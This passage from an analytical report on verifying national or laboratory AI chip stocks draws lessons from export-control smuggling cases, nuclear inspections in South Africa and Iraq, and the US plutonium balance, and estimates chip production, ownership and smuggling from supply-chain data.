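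The record of chip arrivals may also need correcting. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had allowed the shipments. Whether or not they were allowed, an inspector who searched only for deliveries to "Megaspeed" after June 2025 could have missed them.

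### Supermicro and the servers that seemed to be there

In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege a deception that a simple count would not have revealed. Supermicro is a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang of its Taiwan office, and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, with conspiring to divert servers to China. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) notes that the company is not a defendant.

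The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarizes an indictment involving a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that the company posed as the final user while sending servers on to China. The summary gives a figure for only some of these shipments, at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI quotes a passage in the indictment alleging that most of the servers went to China, and estimates their value at between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

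Prosecutors also allege that the conspirators used false documents and non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's auditors and, later, a government inspector. An inspector who counted the replicas as servers would have found no discrepancy. The physical count in the chip balance should therefore include only working, identified chips.

Nvidia had already asked Supermicro and Dell to verify that buyers in Southeast Asia still had their servers, according to a report by The Information cited in Fortune (2025). Supermicro had also checked its own exports. In 2024, while the alleged smuggling scheme was under way, a board member reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone at the company had tried to evade the controls, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. Eleven transactions are a tiny sample, and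 reviewing paperwork is a poor way to find fraud that relies on false documents.

Only Sun has pleaded guilty so far. On October 8, 2026, he did so on four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The court will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin in March 2027. Chang had not appeared in court as of October 2026.

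Supermicro said in August that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said on November 13 that it was investigating possible false declarations in server purchases and that Supermicro had given it only limited help. The company disputes this and says it has been responsive, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*.

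Sun's plea is much stronger evidence of a conspiracy than an indictment is. It doesn't establish Liaw's guilt or show how many of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. Investigators would still have to trace the servers by serial number to learn how many did.

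## What South Africa and Iraq show about incomplete records

In the early 1990s, inspectors in South Africa and Iraq had to judge whether each state had given up everything it was supposed to, even though some records no longer existed. South Africa had kept most of the operating records of its uranium plants and let inspectors question the officials responsible for them. Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons and, by its own account, most of the documents too. The IAEA accepted the most important part of South Africa's account in 1993. Iraq's account was still unresolved ten years later, when the United States and Britain invaded.

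### South Africa's declaration

South Africa secretly built six nuclear devices and had enough highly enriched uranium for a seventh. In February 1990 its president ordered the state arms company, Armscor, to dismantle them. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that by September 6, 1991, Armscor had melted down the uranium and returned all of it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, which ran the enrichment plants. South Africa signed a safeguards agreement on September 16. Its declaration listed the nuclear material it held on September 30, which was in effect the baseline date.

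The declaration included the uranium from the bombs but did not mention the bombs. South Africa admitted to them only in March 1993, the day after it finished destroying most of the secret documents. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), published six months before the admission, had found "no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete. While preparing that report, inspectors visited Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari Desert, and found no evidence that anyone had tested a nuclear device there. They were right, but they did not report the two deep shafts that South Africa had dug there in the 1970s for nuclear tests.

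### Reconstructing the uranium account

The inspectors mainly wanted to know whether South Africa had made more highly enriched uranium than it declared. A pilot plant had produced all of it between 1978 and 1989. An enrichment plant separates uranium into a product with more uranium-235 than the feed and a much larger amount of depleted uranium with less. It doesn't create or destroy uranium-235, so the quantities should balance:

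uranium-235 in feed = uranium-235 in product + uranium-235 in depleted uranium + losses

When the inspectors did this calculation, they found an apparent discrepancy. Neither IAEA report gives its size, but the 1992 report suggests a likely cause. The plant had measured its valuable enriched product carefully but had no formal program for checking measurements of the depleted uranium, which managers considered nearly worthless.

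A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a plant processes 100,000 kg of natural uranium, containing 711 kg of uranium-235, and makes 350 kg of product that is 90 percent uranium-235. The product contains 315 kg of uranium-235, so the other 396 kg must be in the depleted uranium, which is about 0.40 percent uranium-235. If a poor instrument reads 0.35 percent, the plant will record only 349 kg there. Measurement error alone would then leave 47 kg unaccounted for, which is nearly two significant quantities.

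South Africa at first offered only the pilot plant's operating records. The inspectors found these insufficient and also obtained accounting records, electricity data, records of past uranium shipments and the operator's annual figures for material unaccounted for. They decided not to rely on the operator's figures because it had lacked instruments to measure uranium inside the equipment and had been unwilling to stop production to drain it. The rules required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s. With so many records, the inspectors checked a random selection for consistency and looked closely at periods when production had risen or fallen. After the 1992 report, they made four more visits, went through the history of the plant's shutdowns with its officials and reduced the discrepancy substantially.

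They also used thousands of operating records and technical reports on chemical losses to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made. If South Africa had left both a secret delivery of feed and the resulting product out of its books, the balance would still have closed, but the plant's estimated capacity might have been too large for its declared output. The check was especially useful because South Africa had withheld the shipping documents for some imported uranium to protect the identity of its suppliers.

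### What the IAEA concluded

The IAEA worded its 1993 conclusion cautiously. Allowing for normal uncertainty in old records, it found it "reasonable to conclude" that the pilot plant's balance "is consistent with the uranium feed". It also found it "reasonable to conclude" that the amounts of highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced "are consistent with the amounts declared in the initial report". The IAEA did not claim that the discrepancy had disappeared or that South Africa had proved it had nothing else.

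A larger plant, which made low-enriched uranium for power stations, also had an unexplained gap in its balance, but the inspectors had given it lower priority. They reached their conclusion about weapons material without waiting to resolve it. A chip inspectorate could likewise start with missing chips of the newest type and leave an old storeroom until later.

The inspectors also had to establish whether the weapons were gone. Armscor's records of the highly enriched uranium were detailed enough to match against the Atomic Energy Corporation's accounts, and an audit found that all of it had come back. Neither organization had kept transfer records for natural and depleted uranium, because both treated it as ordinary metal. Handwritten lists covered the dismantling of the five deliverable weapons, but nobody had kept any for the demonstration device or the experimental ones. The inspectors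 compared the lists with logbooks from when the weapons were built, and checked the identification numbers on the remaining parts.

South Africa gave inspectors access to every facility they asked to visit, including some they had identified themselves. The case was unusually favorable because the government had already decided to disarm and only one plant had made the country's highly enriched uranium. An AI lab buys its chips from another company, so it has no production logs that inspectors could use to work out how many it should own. The closest parallel to South Africa is a state that makes its own chips, if inspectors can obtain the foundry's operating records as well as its sales records.

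### Iraq destroys its weapons without witnesses

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles under international supervision, and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to do the inspections. Iraq handed over many weapons but secretly kept others for about two months. According to Iraqi officials, Hussein Kamal, who ran the military industries, ordered these destroyed in July 1991. Iraq later said it had wanted to remove items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process with UNSCOM".

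This saved Iraq no time. UNSCOM had to build a material balance for each type of weapon:

unaccounted for = imports + production − use in war and tests − verified destruction

Iraq had blown up, burned, melted or buried many of the items without an inspector present, so UNSCOM could accept Iraq's claims of destruction only where it found documents or countable remains. It concluded that it had accounted for 817 of the 819 Scud missiles Iraq had imported. It had much less success with chemical and biological agents, because investigators could not measure how many liters Iraq had poured into the ground years earlier.

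UNSCOM also had good reason to distrust Iraq's explanations. Iraq had denied having a biological weapons program and converted its main production plant to civilian use as a disguise. In July 1995, after UNSCOM had gathered overwhelming evidence, Iraq admitted to making biological agents but still denied putting them into weapons. After Hussein Kamal defected the next month, Iraq handed over boxes of documents from his chicken farm and made new disclosures.

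UNSCOM's inspections ended in December 1998. Its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), began work in Iraq in November 2002. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), dated March 6, 2003, sorted about 100 open questions into 29 groups. These were some of the largest:

| Item | Iraq's account | Gap or estimate in 2003 | Why it was unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
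| Scud-type warheads | 819 imported, 121 made in Iraq | About 50 | Inspectors found no matching remains |
| R-400 bombs | 1,550 made | At least 300 to 350 | Iraq said it had destroyed the list of serial numbers |
| Mustard gas shells | 13,500 left before the Gulf War | About 550 | Iraq had offered several explanations |
| Chemical bombs dropped from aircraft | Used in the war with Iran | 6,526 | An air force document showed fewer bombs used than Iraq had declared |
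| Anthrax | 8,445 liters made, all of it used or destroyed | About 10,000 liters | UNMOVIC doubted both the production figure and the destruction |

The gap of 6,526 bombs came from comparing two sets of records. Iraq explained that the air force document left out three airbases whose records had been lost in 1991. For the R-400s, Iraq dug up a destruction site for physical evidence. By March 3, 2003, it had recovered eight complete bombs, 94 base plates and more than 250 fragments. UNMOVIC did not expect this to settle the matter, because the base plates of chemical and biological bombs were indistinguishable and nobody knew how many bombs Iraq had made.

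### From a gap to a hidden stock

For most items, UNMOVIC wrote only that it could not rule out that some remained. For anthrax, it stated a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 liters had not been destroyed "and may still exist".

UNMOVIC had information that Iraq held 7,000 liters more biological agent in 1991 than it had declared, and thought the extra was probably anthrax. Fermenters at two plants could have made that much in the first two weeks of January 1991. This would have taken about 140 kg of yeast extract, and Iraq said that 167 kg had been lost or stolen. UNMOVIC also believed that Iraq had moved about 10,000 liters of anthrax away from its main production plant during the war. It thought Iraq was unlikely to have brought the anthrax back for destruction in July 1991, when inspectors might have arrived at any time.

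This was a good argument that Iraq's account was false, but much weaker evidence that the anthrax still existed. Iraq could have made more than it admitted and destroyed it at another place or time. UNMOVIC allowed for this by asking for proof of any later destruction, but its main conclusion was about a surviving stock.

The United States and Britain gave the threat of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as their main reason for invading in March 2003, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Report Concludes Iraq Had No WMD When Invaded* (2004). The Iraq Survey Group, with more than 1,200 British and American experts, then searched the occupied country with unlimited access, as the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Report, Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2004) notes. The group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. Its head, Charles Duelfer,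 told the US Senate that Iraq had also destroyed its biological stockpile after the Gulf War, according to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*.

Iraq had therefore destroyed much of the stock it appeared to be hiding in 2003, but it lacked proof. The Iraq Survey Group did recover a few old chemical munitions in 2004 and thought more might turn up. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein had intended to restart chemical weapons work once sanctions ended, so the absence of a stockpile didn't mean Iraq had been acting in good faith.

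A gap is evidence of hiding only if an honest party would be less likely to have one. Suppose inspectors initially think there is a one-in-five chance that a state is hiding weapons, and that a state hiding weapons would certainly show a gap. If the state has destroyed its records, even an honest account might show a gap nine times in ten. Finding one then raises the chance of hiding only from 20 percent to about 22 percent:

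0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.22

If the records were good enough that an honest account would show such a gap only one time in ten, the same finding would raise the chance to about 71 percent. Destroying records makes a gap more likely and therefore less informative. Inspectors should weigh the destruction separately, since it may be suspicious in itself, especially if it began when the talks did.

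Iraq is a harder case than most chip handovers would be. It had lost a war, was under sanctions and had deceived inspectors for years. It could also have grown new anthrax from a small sample, whereas a hidden chip cannot produce more chips. But a custodian that finds a gap in the records will probably never get an answer as clear as the one in Iraq, because it won't have an occupying army or the freedom to search an entire country.

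### What the United States cannot explain

Even an owner with no one to deceive can have a large gap. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012) covers all the plutonium that the department and its predecessors acquired over 65 years, including the plutonium in nuclear weapons:

| Entry | Metric tons |
|---|---|
| Produced or received | 111.7 |
| Used, decayed, discarded or sent elsewhere | −14.0 |
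| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 |
| Inventory difference | −2.4 |
| Stock on September 30, 2009 | 95.4 |

"Inventory difference" is the American term for MUF. The American inventory difference is 2.4 metric tons, which is about 2 percent of everything the government acquired and equals 300 significant quantities. It was 2.8 metric tons in 1994, before workers recovered about 0.4 metric tons while clearing out two former weapons plants, Rocky Flats in Colorado and Hanford in Washington State.

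The department thinks underestimates of the plutonium in waste explain much of the remainder. Before 1970, Rocky Flats had poor instruments for measuring plutonium in waste drums. Its original records listed 332.5 kg in the waste it shipped to Idaho between 1954 and 1970, but a later study estimated 1,101.2 kg. The extra 769 kg would account for most of the 0.9 metric tons missing at Rocky Flats. The department had not yet subtracted it from the published difference, so the 2.4 metric tons include plutonium whose likely location is known.

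These waste estimates are uncertain. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex* gives a preliminary estimate that the weapons plants discarded 12.7 metric tons, compared with 7.8 in the department's balance. Using the higher figure would turn the shortage of 2.4 metric tons into a surplus of 2.5. The two estimates may not cover the same material, but the comparison suggests that the error in the waste figures could be larger than the shortage.

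A two percent discrepancy would be too large to accept for chips, because 8,000 out of 400,000 could be missing. In both South Africa and the United States, the weakest records were of material that managers considered worthless. A laboratory's worst records are likewise likely to be of old chips, failed boards and scrap, so the inspectorate should secure those records first.

### Records and destruction in a chip handover

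A laboratory should stop deleting records on the day that talks begin. For chips, the closest thing to the pilot plant's operating records is the log of the scheduling software, which assigns jobs to chips. Inspectors can use it to estimate how many chips were working:

minimum number of chips = chip-hours used ÷ hours in the period

If the logs show 320 million chip-hours in January, which has 744 hours, at least 430,000 chips were working that month. A laboratory that declares 400,000 chips on June 1 has to explain what happened to the other 30,000. This method gives only a minimum, because idle chips add no chip-hours to the logs and a hidden cluster may keep its own logs. Inspectors should also compare the logs with repair records and electricity bills, and be able to speak privately with the staff who ran the machines. They should check the staff lists too. Iraq named fewer than 132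 experts for its whole chemical weapons program, while UNMOVIC had records of more than 325 at a single establishment.

Nobody should destroy any chips after talks begin unless an inspector is present. In practice, a witnessed destruction could go like this:

1. The laboratory submits a list of the chips, with their serial numbers and types.
2. Inspectors read each chip's electronic identifier, or examine the chip itself if it no longer works.
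3. They watch and film the chips from that check until a machine has crushed the silicon.
4. Both sides sign the list, and the inspectors keep the remains until they have closed the account.

Iraq's excavations show why chips have to be counted before they are crushed. Fragments may prove that chips of a certain type were destroyed, but rarely how many.

The parties also need to agree on what counts as destroyed. One test in South Africa was whether restoring an item would be faster or cheaper than redesigning or rebuilding it. Inspectors watched Armscor fill the Kalahari test shafts with sand and reinforced concrete until reopening them would be harder or costlier than building new ones. Cutting up an AI chip's circuit board would not be enough, since a repair shop might move the intact chip to another board.

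Witnesses can't help with chips that the laboratory scrapped before the talks. Inspectors can look for a recycler's records or weigh the surviving scrap, but sometimes they will find nothing conclusive.

### When a discrepancy stays unresolved

The inspectorate therefore needs a finding between "accounted for" and "diverted". At the hypothetical laboratory, 1,800 chips were still missing and 600 were still unlisted after the inspectors had checked its explanations. If the inspectors can learn nothing more, they should list these chips as unresolved, with their serial numbers and why each inquiry failed.

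For each group of open issues, UNMOVIC listed what Iraq could do to help settle them, partly to protect Iraq from changing demands. However, some of the steps required documents that Iraq said it did not have, such as two diaries covering the destruction of missile fuel. An honest party that lacks the required documents can never comply, so the rules for a handover should allow other kinds of evidence and set a date after which an item stays on the unresolved list without blocking the transfer.

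The custodian can then plan for the possibility that the chips still exist. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about four and a half years if all 1,800 are H100s, and less than two years if they are the newer type. A custodian might accept the smaller risk and continue the search, but insist on closer monitoring before accepting the larger one. UNMOVIC similarly suggested that stronger long-term monitoring might compensate for missing proof on questions that nobody could resolve.

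## Estimating the chip stock from the supply chain

Balancing the accounts cannot reveal chips that were never recorded in them. To look for those chips, inspectors can estimate how many chips the world's factories have made, work out how many the laboratory or state acquired, and compare that number with the declaration. If the declaration is far below the estimate, either the declaration omits chips or the estimate is too high, so inspectors need to know how large the estimate's error could be.

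### Revenue divided by price

Chip makers rarely disclose how many chips they have sold, but companies listed on a stock exchange have to publish their revenue. Epoch AI uses this to estimate Nvidia's output:

chips sold = revenue from AI hardware × share from one type of chip ÷ average price

Nvidia reported $111.0 billion in revenue from AI computing products for the nine months to October 2025. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 percent of such revenue comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services. Nvidia's remarks to investors suggest that Blackwell chips brought in perhaps 75 to 85 percent of the hardware revenue. Epoch AI's price ranges for the two main Blackwell models average about $35,000 to $45,000 per chip, and are wide because Nvidia sells some chips singly and others in complete racks. One Blackwell chip has roughly the computing power of 2.3 to 2.5 H100s, depending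 on the version.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported revenue | $111.0 billion | $111.0 billion | $111.0 billion | 1.00 |
| Hardware only | $105.5 billion | $107.7 billion | $109.9 billion | 1.04 |
| Blackwell only | $79.1 billion | $86.1 billion | $93.4 billion | 1.18 |
| Divided by price | 1.76 million chips | 2.15 million chips | 2.67 million chips | 1.52 |
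| In H100-equivalents | 4.0 million | 5.2 million | 6.7 million | 1.65 |

The low column uses every assumption that lowers the count, and the high column uses every one that raises it. Unrelated errors partly cancel, so a more realistic gap between low and high is about 34 percent instead of 65 percent. Most of that gap comes from the price assumption.

Inspectors can test the method against shipment figures that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since disclosed. He said the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, but he was counting the two dies in each chip, so the figure is three million chips. Epoch AI's model gave 2.54 million, about 15 percent too few. For the previous generation, which includes the H100, it gave 4.3 million, compared with Huang's four million. These are good results for outsiders working from public documents, but the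 Blackwell error of 460,000 chips is larger than the invented laboratory's stock of 400,000.

Estimates for other companies can be much further off. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. It had been extrapolating from one large Amazon project, and switched to sales volumes that Amazon had disclosed.

### Packaging and memory

Inspectors can also estimate production from the supply of inputs that AI chips need. Most leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory chips placed beside the processor, and CoWoS, an advanced packaging process that TSMC uses to join the processor and memory into one unit. Dividing the output of either by the amount each AI chip requires gives an upper limit on how many chips the makers could have finished.

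Inspectors can estimate the number of AI chips more accurately from the supply of advanced packaging (CoWoS) and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than from the silicon wafers that carry the processors. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor wafers. Phones and ordinary computers used much of the remaining wafer supply. If inspectors misjudge the AI companies' share of wafers by one percentage point, their chip count will be off by about 8 percent. The same error in the companies' share of packaging or memory would change the count by about 1 percent.

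The estimate still depends on the mix of chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and an H200 has 141, so 141 million gigabytes would be enough for one million H200s or about 1.76 million H100s. Epoch AI also allows for the time between making a part and shipping the finished chip, and for chips that Nvidia and AMD have made but not yet sold.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* starts with Epoch's own estimates of chip sales and calculates how many parts those chips would have needed. This can reveal sales estimates that exceed what the factories could have supplied, but it isn't an independent count. Trade statistics are closer to one, and SemiAnalysis' *Sample Chipbook* (2026) tracks Korean exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the output of Taiwanese server makers and Taiwan's memory imports. An inspectorate could use such figures to check the chip designers' accounts, though some exported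 memory will still be in warehouses rather than in chips.

### From world production to one owner

The next step is to divide the world's chips among their owners. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, according to the edition of its figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cited in July 2026. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to everyone else.

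Koopmanschap and Barten call these figures chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That share of 20.2 million, plus Epoch AI's estimates for CoreWeave and xAI, comes to 15.7 million:

| Owner | Millions of H100-equivalents, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
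| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 |
| CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| Chinese owners, excluding smuggled chips | 1.12 |
| Everyone else | 3.36 |

Chinese owners must have far more than 1.12 million physical chips. Reuters cited analysts' estimates that Nvidia sold about a million H20s, weakened chips for the Chinese market, in 2024 alone, and each counts as only a fraction of an H100.

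These totals are also nearly a year old. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which lists a November 24, 2026 update to its sales database, estimates that new computing capacity doubles every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs, equivalent to two million H100s, or a tenth of the entire stock at the end of 2025.

A chip can have an unidentified owner without being hidden. "Everyone else" includes dozens of smaller cloud companies and government-backed projects in countries such as France and Canada. It also includes Tesla, which has told investors that it has 120,000 H100-equivalents. A tax office or distributor could identify many more of these owners than Epoch AI can from public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and they treat that number as a rough limit on the size of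 the largest hidden cluster.

That limit doesn't cover chips hidden by known owners. Epoch AI divided up Nvidia's revenue using company statements and analysts' estimates, such as a 21 percent share for Microsoft. It did not trace the 15.7 million chips to buildings. An error of one percentage point in Microsoft's share would be 100,000 H100-equivalents for every ten million that Nvidia has sold. Microsoft could keep a secret cluster of that size, and all of it would still count as traced. In April 2026, Epoch AI also corrected its own figures after counting about a million of Oracle's H100-equivalents a second time under "everyone else".

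Ownership is the wrong measure for a laboratory that rents its compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes separate estimates of how much compute five leading developers use. For a state, where the chips are may matter more than who owns or uses them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate, based on customs and production data, that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

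CoreWeave shows how precise an estimate for a single company can be. It disclosed that it had 250,000 chips at the end of 2024 and published its data centers' power capacity for each quarter of 2025. Epoch AI divided the added capacity by the power each new chip needs, and estimated that CoreWeave had 781,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 758,000 to 805,000. At assumed rental prices, those chips would have earned $4.93 billion that year, compared with the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

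Such an interval implies a standard error of about 14,000 H100-equivalents. Under the rule used to calculate the detectable loss at a plutonium plant, a gap would have to be 3.3 × 14,000, or about 47,000 H100-equivalents, for inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of noticing it. That is almost six times the 8,000 H100s needed for the year-long training run. Most companies publish less than CoreWeave, so estimates for them would be worse.

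### Chips that reached China illegally

An estimate of China's stock also has to include smuggled chips, because the chip maker's accounts attribute them to buyers elsewhere. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI estimated the number smuggled in 2024 and 2025 using evidence of chips leaving lawful trade, which it calls diversion, and of dealers selling them inside China, which it calls resale. Nearly every smuggled chip has to go through both steps, so the total based on diversion should roughly match the total based on resale.

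The diversion estimate starts with cases from indictments and news reports. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and the allegations about Supermicro and Megaspeed make up nearly 90 percent of that. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. It then adjusted for cases that nobody has discovered:

smuggled compute = diversions that really happened ÷ detection rate

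The detection rate is the share of smuggling that journalists or investigators have found. Epoch AI's central value is 25 percent, with a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent (a footnote gives 60 as the upper end). Nobody has measured this rate. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It argues that smuggling is easier to detect than to stop, because catching a repeat offender can also expose earlier shipments.

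Most of the uncertainty comes from the assumed detection rate. If 150,000 H100-equivalents of detected diversions are real, the total would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10 percent, 600,000 at 25 percent and about 190,000 at 80 percent. Epoch AI's full diversion estimate has a median of about 530,000 and a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, nearly the same range.

For resale, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by their average sales and then added chips that buyers had imported without a dealer:

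chips per year = dealers × chips sold per dealer ÷ share of chips sold through dealers

The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI allowed for 38 to 150 dealers that year and assumed that they handled about 82 percent of smuggled chips. If 75 dealers sold 1,600 chips each, the total, including chips smuggled through other channels, would be about 146,000. Sales per dealer is the weakest figure, and Epoch AI used a range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It raised the upper limit for April to July 2025, when a US ban on the H20 pushed buyers toward smugglers. The resale estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

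Epoch AI then averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to diversion. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This interval is narrower than either estimate's own because independent errors partly cancel when averaged. But five cases appear in both sets of evidence, so the errors are not fully independent and the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

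Two earlier estimates came out lower. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) covered 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their work through 2025. Epoch AI compares the results as follows, with 90 percent intervals in parentheses:

| Period | Earlier estimate, H100-equivalents | Epoch AI, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
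| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Epoch AI's median for both years is 47 percent higher than ChinaTalk's in H100-equivalents but only 23 percent higher in number of chips, mainly because Epoch AI assumed smugglers had moved more of the newest models. The three estimates broadly agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modeled its resale estimate on CNAS's method.

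Trade statistics provide evidence of smuggling that doesn't require guessing a detection rate. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $40,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for 80,000 Blackwell chips. Some of the difference may be innocent, since customs agencies can value goods differently or disagree about where a shipment came from. The difference would also not include chips smuggled past both countries' customs.

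Smuggled chips don't add to the world total, because Nvidia's sales already include them. Epoch AI assumes that none came from CoreWeave, xAI or the largest cloud companies, so its estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be about a fifth of the 3.36 million attributed to everyone else. They would raise China's stock from 1.12 million to nearly 1.8 million. If China handed over its compute, a declaration based only on lawful imports and domestic production could therefore omit more than a third of what it has.

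### What a hidden data center has to buy

Anyone hiding a cluster also needs equipment to run it, and the companies that sell this equipment keep their own records. Inspectors could ask them for records of large orders whose buyer or delivery address doesn't match any declared site.

| Purchase | What it can reveal | Innocent uses |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | The most power a site can draw, often long before any chips arrive | Factories, housing, electric vehicle charging |
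| Backup generators | How much equipment the owner wants to keep running in a blackout | Hospitals, ordinary data centers |
| Chillers | How much heat the owner expects to remove | Offices, cold storage, factories |
| Network switches | Roughly how many chips are to work together | Cloud and telephone companies |
| Optical cable | Fast links between racks or buildings | Telephone and internet networks |

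Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts. A site of that size might have five 2.5-megawatt backup generators, one of them a spare, and enough chillers to remove 10 megawatts of heat. An equipment maker would remember an order that large, but the buyer might be a factory rather than a data center.

Network equipment is more distinctive. In a standard two-layer network, 2,048 chips with one fast connection each need 96 switches with 64 ports each, and about 4,100 links. The chips would fill 256 servers, and an ordinary data center with that many servers might need fewer than 20 switches. A large order for fast switches by a company with no known data center is therefore a good lead, especially if the same address has also received transformers and chillers.

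An owner who expects this search can split orders among contractors, buy used equipment or move into an old factory that already has a strong power supply. A cluster of a few hundred chips may need only equipment that a local distributor stocks. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements, and their list of monitoring methods has no separate category for purchases of power, cooling or network equipment. Only two of the proposals include financial intelligence.

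### Following the money

Analysts can use a company's accounts to correct a chip estimate even when the accounts don't list chips. Epoch AI had estimated Meta's share of Nvidia's data-center revenue at about 11 percent. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia equipment would have been a shrinking part of Meta's investment spending, even as Meta was investing more in AI. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate to about 13 percent.

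A mismatch between reported spending and the number of chips can also show inspectors what to investigate. The Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia chips for a data center in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI calculated that this many chips should have cost about $20 billion, including network equipment, and suggested that the larger sum might cover more chips or other construction costs. An inspector with access to the contract could find out what the extra money was for.

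Inspectors with legal powers could also obtain loan agreements, insurance policies and tax returns. A lender that accepts chips as security will probably want a list of them. If a laboratory claims tax deductions for the falling value of 420,000 chips but declares only 400,000, it has to explain the other 20,000. The laboratory will usually have prepared these documents before the handover, for lenders, insurers and tax authorities it had reason not to mislead.

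The larger a company is, the more spending it could hide. At $31,000 each, 8,000 H100s cost about $248 million. A small firm would struggle to conceal that, but it is only about 0.2 percent of the roughly $110 billion that Microsoft invested in 2025. A state can put the purchase in a secret military budget.

Suppliers' accounts are useful mainly for measuring the whole market. Culpium's *Tracking the AI Compute Rollout With Taiwan Monthly Data* uses the monthly revenue figures of companies listed in Taiwan, which the stock exchange sorts into narrow industry categories. The figures can show a surge in production within weeks, but inspectors would need the companies' customer lists to learn who bought the hardware.

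### A few factories, and China's own

All these estimates are easier because so few companies produce advanced chips. TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of them, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate the memory market. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. An inspectorate with records from these five companies could cover almost the whole supply of the most advanced chips.

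The current shortage also makes secret production at these companies harder. In early 2025, TSMC was using only about 70 percent of its capacity for one of its most advanced processes, so it could have made extra wafers without delaying anyone's order. Since late 2025 it has run at or above full capacity, so a secret batch would probably take wafers from a waiting customer. New factories take two to four years to build, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert factory for the most advanced AI chips infeasible today.

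However, these records would not show who has the chips now. An inspectorate would also need help from Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands, which are not necessarily parties to the handover.

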